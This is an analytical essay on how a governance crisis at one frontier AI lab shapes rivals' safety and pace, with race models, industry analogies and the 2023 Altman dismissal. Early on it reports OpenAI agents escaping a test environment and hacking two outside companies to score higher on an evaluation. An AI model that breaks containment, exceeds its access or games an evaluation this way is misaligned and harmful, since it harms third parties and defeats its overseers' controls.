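# How a governance crisis at one AI lab affects its rivals' safety and pace

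## Governance shocks and the ways rivals can respond

The few companies that build the most capable general AI models, known as frontier labs, compete for customers, researchers and the lead in capability. Occasionally one of them has a crisis that has little to do with how good its models are. For example, its board may dismiss the chief executive, safety researchers may resign in protest, a government may penalize it, or a model may break out of its test environment. The other labs may then become more or less careful, try to win over that lab's customers and staff, or carry on as before. Their choice matters because one lab behaving well gives little protection if its competitors do not.

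A governance shock is a sudden public event that raises doubts about how a lab is run, overseen or kept safe. The news is about who is in charge, whether the staff trust them and whether the safeguards hold. Rivals also react, often quickly, to product launches and new capabilities, but those events are about what a competitor can sell or what the technology can do.

The two kinds of news often arrive together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists three disclosures from 2026 that show how hard they can be to separate. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. That was capability news, although it led the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. On June 4 Anthropic called for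 a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, which was a policy position. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This was both a governance shock, because OpenAI's containment had failed, and a demonstration of what the agents could do. A rival that tightened its own testing in August could have been reacting to either.

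### The labs and who controls them

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and is now a public benefit corporation, a company that pledges to balance its shareholders' interests with the public good. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's whole board and can replace directors at any time. When the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%.

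Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. It priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, with trading due to start on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that a trust of five people with no financial stake elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

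Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, a conventional listed corporation that also owns about 14% of Anthropic. Meta is also listed, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 61% of the votes. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX, which is now also listed, bought it in February 2026. The business took the name SpaceXAI on July 6, according to *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time* (Lange, 2026), and in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI.

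Differences in how labs are governed determine which crises they can have. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Meta's board could not easily do the same, because Meta's chief executive controls the votes that elect it. A rival with this structure has less to learn or fear from a dismissal like Altman's.

### Five explanations

A rival lab's releases, hiring, safety spending and structural commitments can show whether it is responding carefully or carelessly. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most capable system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which is the level of capability it can handle safely. Trouble starts when the frontier exceeds the safety range. A lab can therefore hire and spend on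 safety research to widen the range, or it can hold back training and releases, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call capability restraint. It can also bind itself in advance through a structural commitment, which is a promise built into its legal form, board, contracts or published policy.

Caution can spread from the lab in crisis to its rivals in several ways. Few outsiders can tell one lab's safeguards from another's, so a failure at one company may reduce trust in all of them. Researchers have looked for the same effect in nuclear power, toys and cars. Lawmakers who had left the industry alone start to draft rules, and a lab that expects rules has a reason to adopt milder ones first and offer them as the standard. Employees at rival labs ask their managers whether the same thing could happen there. Sometimes the shock also gives rivals technical information. For example, engineers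 who read that another lab's agents got out of a test environment check their own. Any of these can lead a rival to delay releases for more testing, add safety staff and funding, and make firmer commitments.

Staff pressure was visible in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development. Axios reports that the signatories, who included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone loses. Because the employees sought an agreement among labs and governments, their petition could leave each lab's next release unchanged.

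Laxity spreads by a different mechanism. Suppose a lab in trouble drops a safeguard to keep up, and neither customers nor regulators punish it. Rivals that keep the same safeguard are now at a disadvantage. One of them drops it too, or rewrites it to apply only if competitors also keep it, which puts any lab still holding out at a greater disadvantage. If this is happening, releases speed up, safety hiring and spending stall, and written commitments become weaker or conditional.

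An experiment in which volunteers played a game gives some support for this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched participants in pairs for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Across 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe when the opponent had just done so; in the fullest regression, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. This finding came from exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it. The data did not support the study's two preregistered hypotheses, that a higher maximum risk would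 make players safer and that players' own attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

A governance crisis at one lab can deter rivals from whatever their managers think caused it, even if the managers are wrong about the cause. This can make a rival safer or less safe. Managers who blame carelessness, such as a gap in a test environment, close the same gap in their own lab, while those who blame a safety measure avoid that measure. If a board dismisses a chief executive it no longer trusts and then faces a staff revolt, one observer may conclude that labs need better boards, and another that no lab should give an independent board that much power. If a lab loses government business because it limits what customers may do with its models, the obvious lesson for a competitor is to set no such limits.

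Deterrence has narrower effects than contagion. Under contagion, a rival that fears regulation or shares in the reputational damage has reason to tighten many practices at once. A deterred rival changes only the practice that was blamed for the crisis. It may even move in the opposite direction from the lab in crisis, which could be strengthening its board while competitors decide that strong boards are dangerous.

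An opportunistic rival can take advantage of a crisis without knowing what caused it. Managers at the affected lab are busy with lawyers, journalists and regulators, while its customers look for a second supplier and its researchers start answering recruiters. The rival responds by bringing a release forward, cutting prices and making job offers, and it spends its money on moving faster. Its hiring can be hard to interpret, because a lab that recruits safety researchers who left a competitor looks cautious but may only want their talent. Commitments are hard to interpret too, since a firm promise also advertises the lab to worried customers and staff.

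The last explanation is common cause, in which the labs change together because the same outside pressure or discovery reached all of them. This could be a new law or a finding like the one Anthropic disclosed in April. If so, labs with no exposure to the governance shock change as much as the others, and some of them change before the shock.

The table lists what we would expect to see at a rival lab in each case. Deterrence has two rows because the outcome depends on what the rival blames for the crisis.

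| Explanation | Releases | Hiring | Safety spending | Structural commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading caution | Later, after more testing | More safety staff | Up | New or firmer |
| Spreading laxity | Sooner | Fewer safety posts | Flat or down | Weaker, or conditional on rivals |
| Deterrence: rival blames carelessness | Later where the same fault could recur | Specialists in that fault | Up on that fault | Firmer on that point |
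| Deterrence: rival blames a safety measure | Unchanged or sooner | Fewer people on that measure | Down on that measure | Rival avoids or removes the measure |
| Opportunism | Sooner | Recruits from the stricken lab, safety staff included | Flat or down | Unchanged, or used as advertising |
| Common cause | All labs shift together | All labs shift together | All labs shift together | All labs shift together, some before the shock |

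### A model of the race when a leader stumbles

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalises opportunism by modelling several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's own *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

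When the teams know one another's capabilities, everything depends on the gap between the top two, written Δ. Say the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and winning on those terms is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), since the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*. The leader is secure as long as overtaking is worth no more than staying behind:

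*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So the leader chooses safety of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

Suppose lab A has capability 1.5, lab B has 0.9, and enmity is 0.8. The gap is 0.6, so lab A chooses safety of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. Lab B would have to cut its safety to 0.15 to draw level, which is worth the same to it as staying second (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15). Then a governance shock hits lab A. Senior researchers leave, projects stall, and its capability falls to 1.1. The gap is now 0.2, so lab A chooses safety of only 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the safety level at which lab B would draw even drops from 0.15 to 0.05. Lab A still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 75%. This increase comes entirely from lab A's loss of capability, since lab B has made no technical progress and neither lab has become more reckless by temperament.

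A collapse would have been less dangerous than this stumble. If the crisis had knocked lab A down to 0.3, lab B would lead by 0.6 and could choose safety of 0.75, as lab A did at the start. Enmity matters as much as the gap. If the shock frightened both labs into caring less about who finished first, and enmity fell from 0.8 to about 0.27, the leader would return to safety of 0.75 even with the narrow gap. A shock can therefore prompt both opportunism and caution, and the two can cancel out.

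A crisis may also change the number of teams, for instance if researchers leave to found their own lab. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and enmity is 0.8, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average disaster risk of 35% for two teams and 46% for three. What the teams know makes an even larger difference. With two teams, the risk is 35% when all capabilities are public, 27% when each team knows only its own, and zero when neither team knows any capabilities. In this model, the hearings, leaks and incident reports that follow a crisis can do harm because they let rivals see how close they are.

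Armstrong and colleagues deliberately kept the model simple. They mention several refinements that they left out: imperfect knowledge of capabilities, enmity that differs from team to team, uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, and a race that unfolds over time. The model also has no customers, employees or regulators, so a team never gains anything from a reputation for safety. Because the model excludes most of the routes by which caution could spread, it cannot be evidence against them.

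Later work fills some of these gaps. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds in which safe teams move more slowly and bear a cost that unsafe teams avoid. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose their pace over time and share a risk of disaster. In that model, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out, so a shock that convinced both firms that the risk was high could end the race. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, which is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result about information. This is probably because ignorance removes the temptation to cut corners in a single sprint, whereas a lasting truce requires each side to see that the other is keeping it.

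Human behaviour in the race game partly supports the 2013 model. Fernández Domingos and Han found that players chose Unsafe less often when ahead and more often when behind, which fits the idea that a comfortable lead leaves room for precautions. However, the effect was fragile. It was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and it applied to cases where both players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

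### Telling the explanations apart

A rival's conduct after a shock will often fit several rows of the table, so the analyst has to rely on dates and comparisons. The usual starting point is an event window, a fixed period after the shock, such as 60 days, whose length the analyst sets before looking at what happened in it. The analyst then compares the rival's conduct in the window with a baseline, which is what its earlier conduct suggests it would have done anyway. A lab that releases a model about every 60 days, and releases one 40 days after a competitor's crisis, may simply have kept to its schedule. A month without a release is also weak evidence of a slowdown. If releases came at random at that average rate, a 30-day window would contain none about 61% of the time even without a shock, so the analyst can detect only large changes in pace by counting releases.

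No single time window suits every kind of response. Job offers, price cuts and public statements can follow within days. Training a model or rewriting a corporate charter takes months, so a short window will miss those responses and may include decisions made long before the crisis. OpenAI completed its October 2025 restructuring after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If a competitor's crisis had come two months before the announcement, the restructuring would have looked like a response to it. Drafts, filings, job advertisements and earlier promises are therefore worth checking for signs that a rival had planned a measure before the shock. If the rival then sped up or enlarged that measure, only the change can count as evidence of a response.

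Comparing an exposed lab with one that the shock could hardly affect helps to detect a common cause. If both delay their releases by two weeks, there is no evidence yet that the shock caused the exposed lab's delay. Suppose instead that a rival publishes stricter rules for test environments three weeks after a breach elsewhere, and that no draft of those rules existed before the breach. If nothing else changes, deterrence is the best guess. If the rival also delays releases and advertises new safety jobs, spreading caution becomes more plausible. If it offers discounts to the stricken company's customers in the same week, it is also acting opportunistically, since one company can respond in several ways at once.

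Stated reasons deserve some weight, but less than conduct, because executives benefit from describing a delay as prudence and a hiring spree as concern for safety. A reason is more convincing if it embarrasses the person giving it or appears in a document written before anyone needed an excuse. Axios quotes Altman telling reporters that pacing AI development is "in everyone's interest" and reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. These are statements, and they alone did not change any release date. Altman also said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. That pause is an action, but OpenAI was the lab in crisis, so it does not yet show how rivals respond.

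Even when used carefully, these methods give only rough answers. Five labs and seven crises give at most 28 pairings of a crisis with a rival, and the pairings are not independent, because the same few managements appear in nearly all of them and react to one another. Some events are also close together. Anthropic's June call for a pause mechanism came 58 days after its April disclosure, and OpenAI's July disclosure came 47 days after that call. A 60-day window starting at either of the first two events therefore includes the next one.

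No comparison lab is completely unaffected by the crisis. If a shared reputation spreads caution among labs, the comparison lab becomes more cautious too, so subtracting its behaviour removes part of the effect being measured. Ownership further complicates the comparison, because Alphabet's stake in Anthropic gives it a financial interest in a competitor of its own lab.

Secrecy is probably the worst obstacle. Outsiders seldom learn what a lab spends on safety, or when its managers decided to hold a model back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, there will be the least evidence about rivals that responded to a crisis by speeding up. Stock market listings may help. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that a public Anthropic would release much more information,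 partly because investors will ask for it. But a listed parent such as Alphabet can publish full accounts without a separate line for AI safety, and Anthropic's shares reached the market only after these crises. For most of 2023 to 2026, the usable evidence consists of announcements, staff moves, policy documents and release dates.

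## What a crisis at one firm did to rivals in other industries

Frontier labs have had only a few crises, all of them recent, whereas other industries have decades of records. A bankruptcy, a reactor accident or a product recall at one company has hurt competitors in some cases and helped them in others. Most of the research measures competitors' share prices or sales rather than their behavior. The results are still useful here, because a company that loses customers over another company's failure has a reason to repair the industry's reputation, while one that gains customers has a reason to try to win more.

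### Bankruptcies and rivals' share prices

Economists usually approach the question with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, use that baseline to predict the return on the days around an announcement, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference, called the abnormal return, measures how much the news changed investors' view of the company's value.

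Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that a company's bankruptcy announcement reduced the value of a portfolio of its competitors by 1% on average, with larger competitors given more weight. Economists call this shared loss contagion, but the term here refers to a fall in the competitors' value, not a change in their conduct.

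The average combines two opposing effects. A bankruptcy can reveal weak demand or rising costs across an industry, which is bad for every company in it, but it also leaves customers looking for a new supplier. Lang and Stulz found that competitors lost more in industries with heavy debt, and in those where their shares had usually moved in step with the bankrupt company's. In highly concentrated industries with little debt, competitors gained. EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide to this research, puts the gain at about 2.2%.

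Concentration matters because, when a few companies hold most of a market, each can expect a large share of a failing competitor's business. Debt magnifies shareholders' losses. Suppose a business is worth $100 million and owes $80 million, so its shares are worth $20 million. If bad news cuts the value of the business by 1%, the shares lose 5%. With debts of only $20 million, the shares would lose 1.25%. A company with little debt can also borrow to pursue the customers a failing competitor loses.

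Later work mostly supports the role of market structure. In *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, Cheng and McDonald found that airlines gained value when a rival went bankrupt, while railroads lost value. Lenders also charged companies more for new and renegotiated loans in the two years surrounding a rival's bankruptcy, according to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, but the increase was smaller in concentrated industries.

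Bankruptcy is a much bigger shock than most governance crises, however. *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (2023) collects earlier estimates of how far a company's shares fell after different kinds of crisis. The drop was more than 20% for bankruptcies, including 21.7% in Lang and Stulz's sample, but about 1% or less for recalls, deceptive advertising and data breaches. A bankrupt company may close, whereas a lab that has just lost its chief executive still has its models and computers, so its rivals have less to gain unless the staff leave as well.

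### When buyers cannot tell companies apart

In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 82 toy recalls, up from 38 the year before. Just over half were for lead, mostly in paint, and 95% involved toys made in China. The recalls therefore cast doubt on manufacturing in China, which almost every large toy company did.

Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, examined monthly US sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. They focused on the last quarter of each year because about half of toy sales come at Christmas, and a short window around each recall would have missed most of the response. They compared companies that had recalled a given type of toy, companies that had recalled only other types, and companies with no recalls.

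Companies with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. When a company had recalled a type of toy, its sales of that type were about 30% lower relative to its other toys. But companies with recalls did not always do worse overall. Mattel had 12 recalls, and its Christmas sales fell 18% after adjusting for sales early in the year, less than the 25% market-wide fall. Tomy had no recalls, but its sales fell more than average. Mattel sold many kinds of toy, so shoppers who avoided one kind could still buy another from it. Tomy depended heavily on preschool vehicles, the category in which another company, RC2, had recalled 1.7 million Thomas the Tank Engine toys.

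The RC2 recalls and one by Mattel show how much a product's resemblance to the recalled toy matters. After RC2's recalls, sales of other manufacturers' Thomas vehicles fell 42.9%, about twice the drop for other companies' toys outside the Thomas brand. After Mattel recalled its Dora the Explorer figures, sales of competitors' Dora products, such as umbrellas and toy kitchens, rose by more than 40%. Shoppers apparently avoided anything that looked like the recalled toy but bought the same character in other forms.

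The 25% figure is less certain than the pattern. Freedman and colleagues had no comparison group of toys that the scare could not have affected, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the general fall the recalls caused. Book sales were flat that year and video game sales rose 43%, so a general fall in spending is an unlikely explanation, though some parents may have wanted video games regardless of the recalls. Without the adjustment for sales early in the year, the whole market fell about 13% from 2006 to 2007, instead of 25%. Still, the version that Freedman and colleagues published in 2012 again reports large losses at companies that had recalled nothing.

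Investors also marked down toy companies' shares. Between May 22 and the end of 2007, an index of companies with recalls fell 25.6%, and an index of those without fell 7.6%. Freedman and colleagues could not tell whether investors feared lost sales or the cost of new rules. Both fears were reasonable, since Congress responded in 2008 by cutting the permitted level of lead in surface paint from 600 parts per million to 90. Every manufacturer had to comply, including those that had never sold a toy with too much lead.

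The Volkswagen scandal allows a better comparison. In September 2015 US regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared the other German carmakers with carmakers from elsewhere. They estimate that the scandal lowered the value consumers placed on the other German companies' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut those companies' annual sales by 34.6%.

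A simple comparison of this kind can exaggerate the loss, because some people who gave up on German cars will have bought Japanese or American ones, which raises sales in the comparison group. Bachmann and colleagues also estimated a model of demand, which can account for such switching. Buyers seem to have treated "German" as a sign of quality, which Volkswagen had damaged for all German carmakers. Volkswagen's rivals from other countries did not share that label.

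Data breaches follow the same pattern. EventStudyTools describes a study of about 168 retailers after hackers stole customer data from the American chain Target in 2013. The other retailers lost value, and those most like Target lost more.

### Self-regulation after Three Mile Island

A company that suffers for a competitor's failure might become safer, or it might wait for the public to forget. The American nuclear industry is the best-known example of companies becoming safer together. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two weeks later President Carter set up a 12-member commission to investigate the accident, the utility that ran the plant, and the readiness of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency responsible for reactor safety. By December the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear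 Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running plants and check whether its members met them.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews, Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force in changing them. Rees considers the result a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' shared risk that another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

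Peer inspection gave INPO much of its influence. Its teams, which included engineers on loan from other utilities, spent days at a plant watching how people worked and reported their findings to the company's chief executive. INPO later began grading plants, and chief executives learned at a private annual meeting how theirs compared, so a poor grade embarrassed them in front of the few dozen people whose opinion mattered most to them.

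Nuclear utilities also had a financial stake in one another's safety. They insured one another through a mutual company, which required members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considered its grades when setting premiums. If an accident caused more damage than the plant's own insurance covered, federal law required every other reactor operator to contribute.

Even with these tools, INPO depended on the regulator. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of management, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure might have failed altogether if the NRC had not had the power to close plants.

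Rees's history is a case study of one industry, so it cannot separate INPO's effect from that of the stricter federal rules that arrived at the same time. The utilities also had strong reasons to cooperate on safety and, unusually, almost no opportunity to exploit a neighbour's trouble, because most were regional monopolies. A utility in Ohio could not take customers from one in Pennsylvania by running its reactors less carefully.

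### Learning from someone else's failure

Fear for their reputation may make companies want to change, but they also need to know what to fix. Evidence on how organisations learn from failure comes from rocket launches, because everyone can see whether a launch succeeded. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) studied orbital launches by companies and government space programmes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426, or about one in eleven, failed. It used a logistic regression, a statistical model of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how an organisation's record affected its chance of failing again.

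Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those with no failures on record. After a year, they also kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. If these rates stayed constant, about 70% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after three years, but only 4% from a success.

These figures are most informative about an organisation's own failures. A competitor is likely to learn less, because it lacks the internal records and seldom feels the same pressure to explain what happened. Madsen and Desai found that organisations learn poorly even from their own near misses. For example, NASA investigated very little after the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during a launch in 2002. The same fault destroyed Columbia the following year, and NASA then examined some 30,000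 documents. Organisations can overlook warnings from another company even more easily than warnings from their own near misses.

An organisation's record of success and failure may also determine where it looks for lessons. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* cites two studies from 2007 in which past success was associated with looking for small improvements close to existing practice, and past failure with looking for new ideas outside the organisation. If labs behave the same way, the rival with the cleanest record will be the least interested in another lab's crisis, even though it may have the same weakness.

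Employees can carry lessons from a failure to another firm even when documents do not. Desai told the University of Colorado Denver that managers may respond to failure by firing people or replacing the entire workforce, when they should treat it as a chance to learn. A rival that hires those people may gain knowledge that the failed organisation has discarded, so hiring them can be both opportunistic and a way to learn.

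Caution also wears off. *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (UT News, 2016) describes research by Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, who found that organisations go through cycles of learning and forgetting. After a serious accident, a company focuses more on safety and less on efficiency and innovation, then gradually shifts back. A rival lab could therefore be more careful two months after a crisis but back to its usual practices a year later.

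### What carries over to frontier labs

Frontier AI is highly concentrated, which, by Lang and Stulz's result, should make rivals more likely to gain from a crisis at one lab than to share the harm. Business customers can often switch to another lab's model quickly, and many already use more than one. The labs differ on the condition about debt. Alphabet and Meta can use their advertising profits to fund a push into a rival's market. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on investors' money, so a crisis that made investors wary of AI companies would probably hurt them more, much as a bankruptcy raises borrowing costs for the rest of an industry.

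Outsiders can seldom compare labs' safeguards, so whether they blame one lab or all of them probably depends on the kind of crisis. Lead paint hurt blameless toy companies because nearly all of them manufactured in China. An AI agent's escape from a test environment likewise raises doubts about testing agents in contained environments, which every frontier lab does. A quarrel between a board and a chief executive looks more like one company's problem, especially to customers of a lab whose founder controls the votes. We therefore expect a containment failure to be more likely to hurt all labs, and rivals to gain more from a boardroom dispute.

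For most of the period, AI labs had no credible regulator. In November 2023, no US agency could inspect a lab's training and order it to stop, as the NRC could with a reactor. The Trump administration became a gatekeeper only after Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026. What a government punishes matters as much as its power to do so. The NRC's power supported INPO because the agency closed a plant for carelessness, but a penalty for setting safety limits would have the opposite effect.

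The labs also lack an equivalent of INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop and share safety practices, but they did not give it the power to grade or penalise its members. The labs have no mutual insurer that could charge careless members higher premiums.

Competition would make such a body difficult to build. A nuclear utility could let a neighbour's engineers into its control room without endangering its business, but a frontier lab that admitted a competitor's engineers would reveal the work its lead depends on. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, teams that know one another's capabilities also take greater risks. Inspectors from organisations that don't sell AI models would reduce that danger, but they would lack the daily experience of running the technology that INPO's borrowed engineers had.

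## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back the following Wednesday. ChatGPT was almost a year old, and OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors. The crisis was about as close to a pure boardroom dispute as a frontier lab is likely to have, since no model had malfunctioned and no regulator had stepped in. If the research on bankruptcies is a guide, rivals in such a concentrated industry should have gained from the crisis.

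### The five days

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board also governed a profit-making company that investors could partly own. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) explains that these investors had to accept in writing that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and owned 49% of the company, but it had no seat on the board. Most directors were independent and held no equity.

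The board had only six members because the directors had quarrelled for more than a year over replacements for those who had left, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Willison (2023). Four of the six dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre. OpenAI (2023) said publicly, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job.

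The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Brockman resigned that evening, and three more people left with him, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Over the weekend, investors and employees pressed for Altman's return while the board looked for a replacement. The board had made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive on Friday. According to The Information, it approached four outsiders about the job, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. By Sunday night it had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft (Robison, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*).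 Nadella also promised a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them.

That promise made it much easier for staff to threaten to leave. On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Besides their loyalties, the employees had money at stake. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, mentions a pending deal that would have let insiders sell their shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

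On November 22 OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Gordon (2023) reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* that the new board included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. A week later OpenAI formalized the arrangements and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board.

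### Why the board acted

Altman's dismissal could deter other boards from dismissing a chief executive over safety only if they believed that safety was the reason for it. OpenAI denied this from the start, telling employees over the weekend that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with its financial, business or safety practices, according to Fortune (2023). The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the old board, according to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024). Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when three new directors also joined.

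Much more came out through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman.

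Jurors heard a similar account from McCauley in May 2026. She said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), and described complaints from senior leaders and resistance to oversight. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that former directors testified to a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

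The complaints about safety were mainly that Altman might have misled people about it. Murati testified that Altman had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review by OpenAI's internal deployment safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, but he admitted under questioning that he had relied on Murati's account and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle the matter.

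Safety concerns therefore only partly explain the dismissal. The directors removed a chief executive they did not trust, and that distrust worried them more because they were supposed to oversee a dangerous technology. McCauley testified that the stakes were about to become much higher. But no director has said that the board removed Altman to stop a particular model or release.

### What rivals did that week

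Commentators expected OpenAI's competitors to benefit almost at once. On Friday night, Albergotti (2023) predicted in *Firing Sam Altman reorders the AI race* that rivals would be "rejoicing" and named Anthropic, Google and Amazon as likely winners.

By Saturday, or Sunday at the latest, OpenAI's directors were discussing a merger with Anthropic. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela had left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with other former colleagues, partly because they thought OpenAI was commercialising its technology too quickly. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that the board had raised the idea while trying to persuade Dario Amodei to replace Altman. He turned down both the job and the merger, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023).

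Sutskever remembered a warmer response. He testified that he joined a call with both Amodeis in which Anthropic's side expressed "excitement" about merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership, but also raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very quickly. He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or the reverse. Because he was on the call, he is a better witness to its tone than people briefed on it afterwards, but he was recalling it almost two years later, had strongly opposed the merger, and still had a financial interest in OpenAI. All the accounts agree that Anthropic did not go ahead.

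Taking over a competitor in crisis is highly opportunistic, but it could have had the opposite effect on the race from poaching staff. It would have put OpenAI under managers who had left the company because they thought it was moving too fast, and it would have reduced the number of competing teams by one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams mean a lower risk of disaster.

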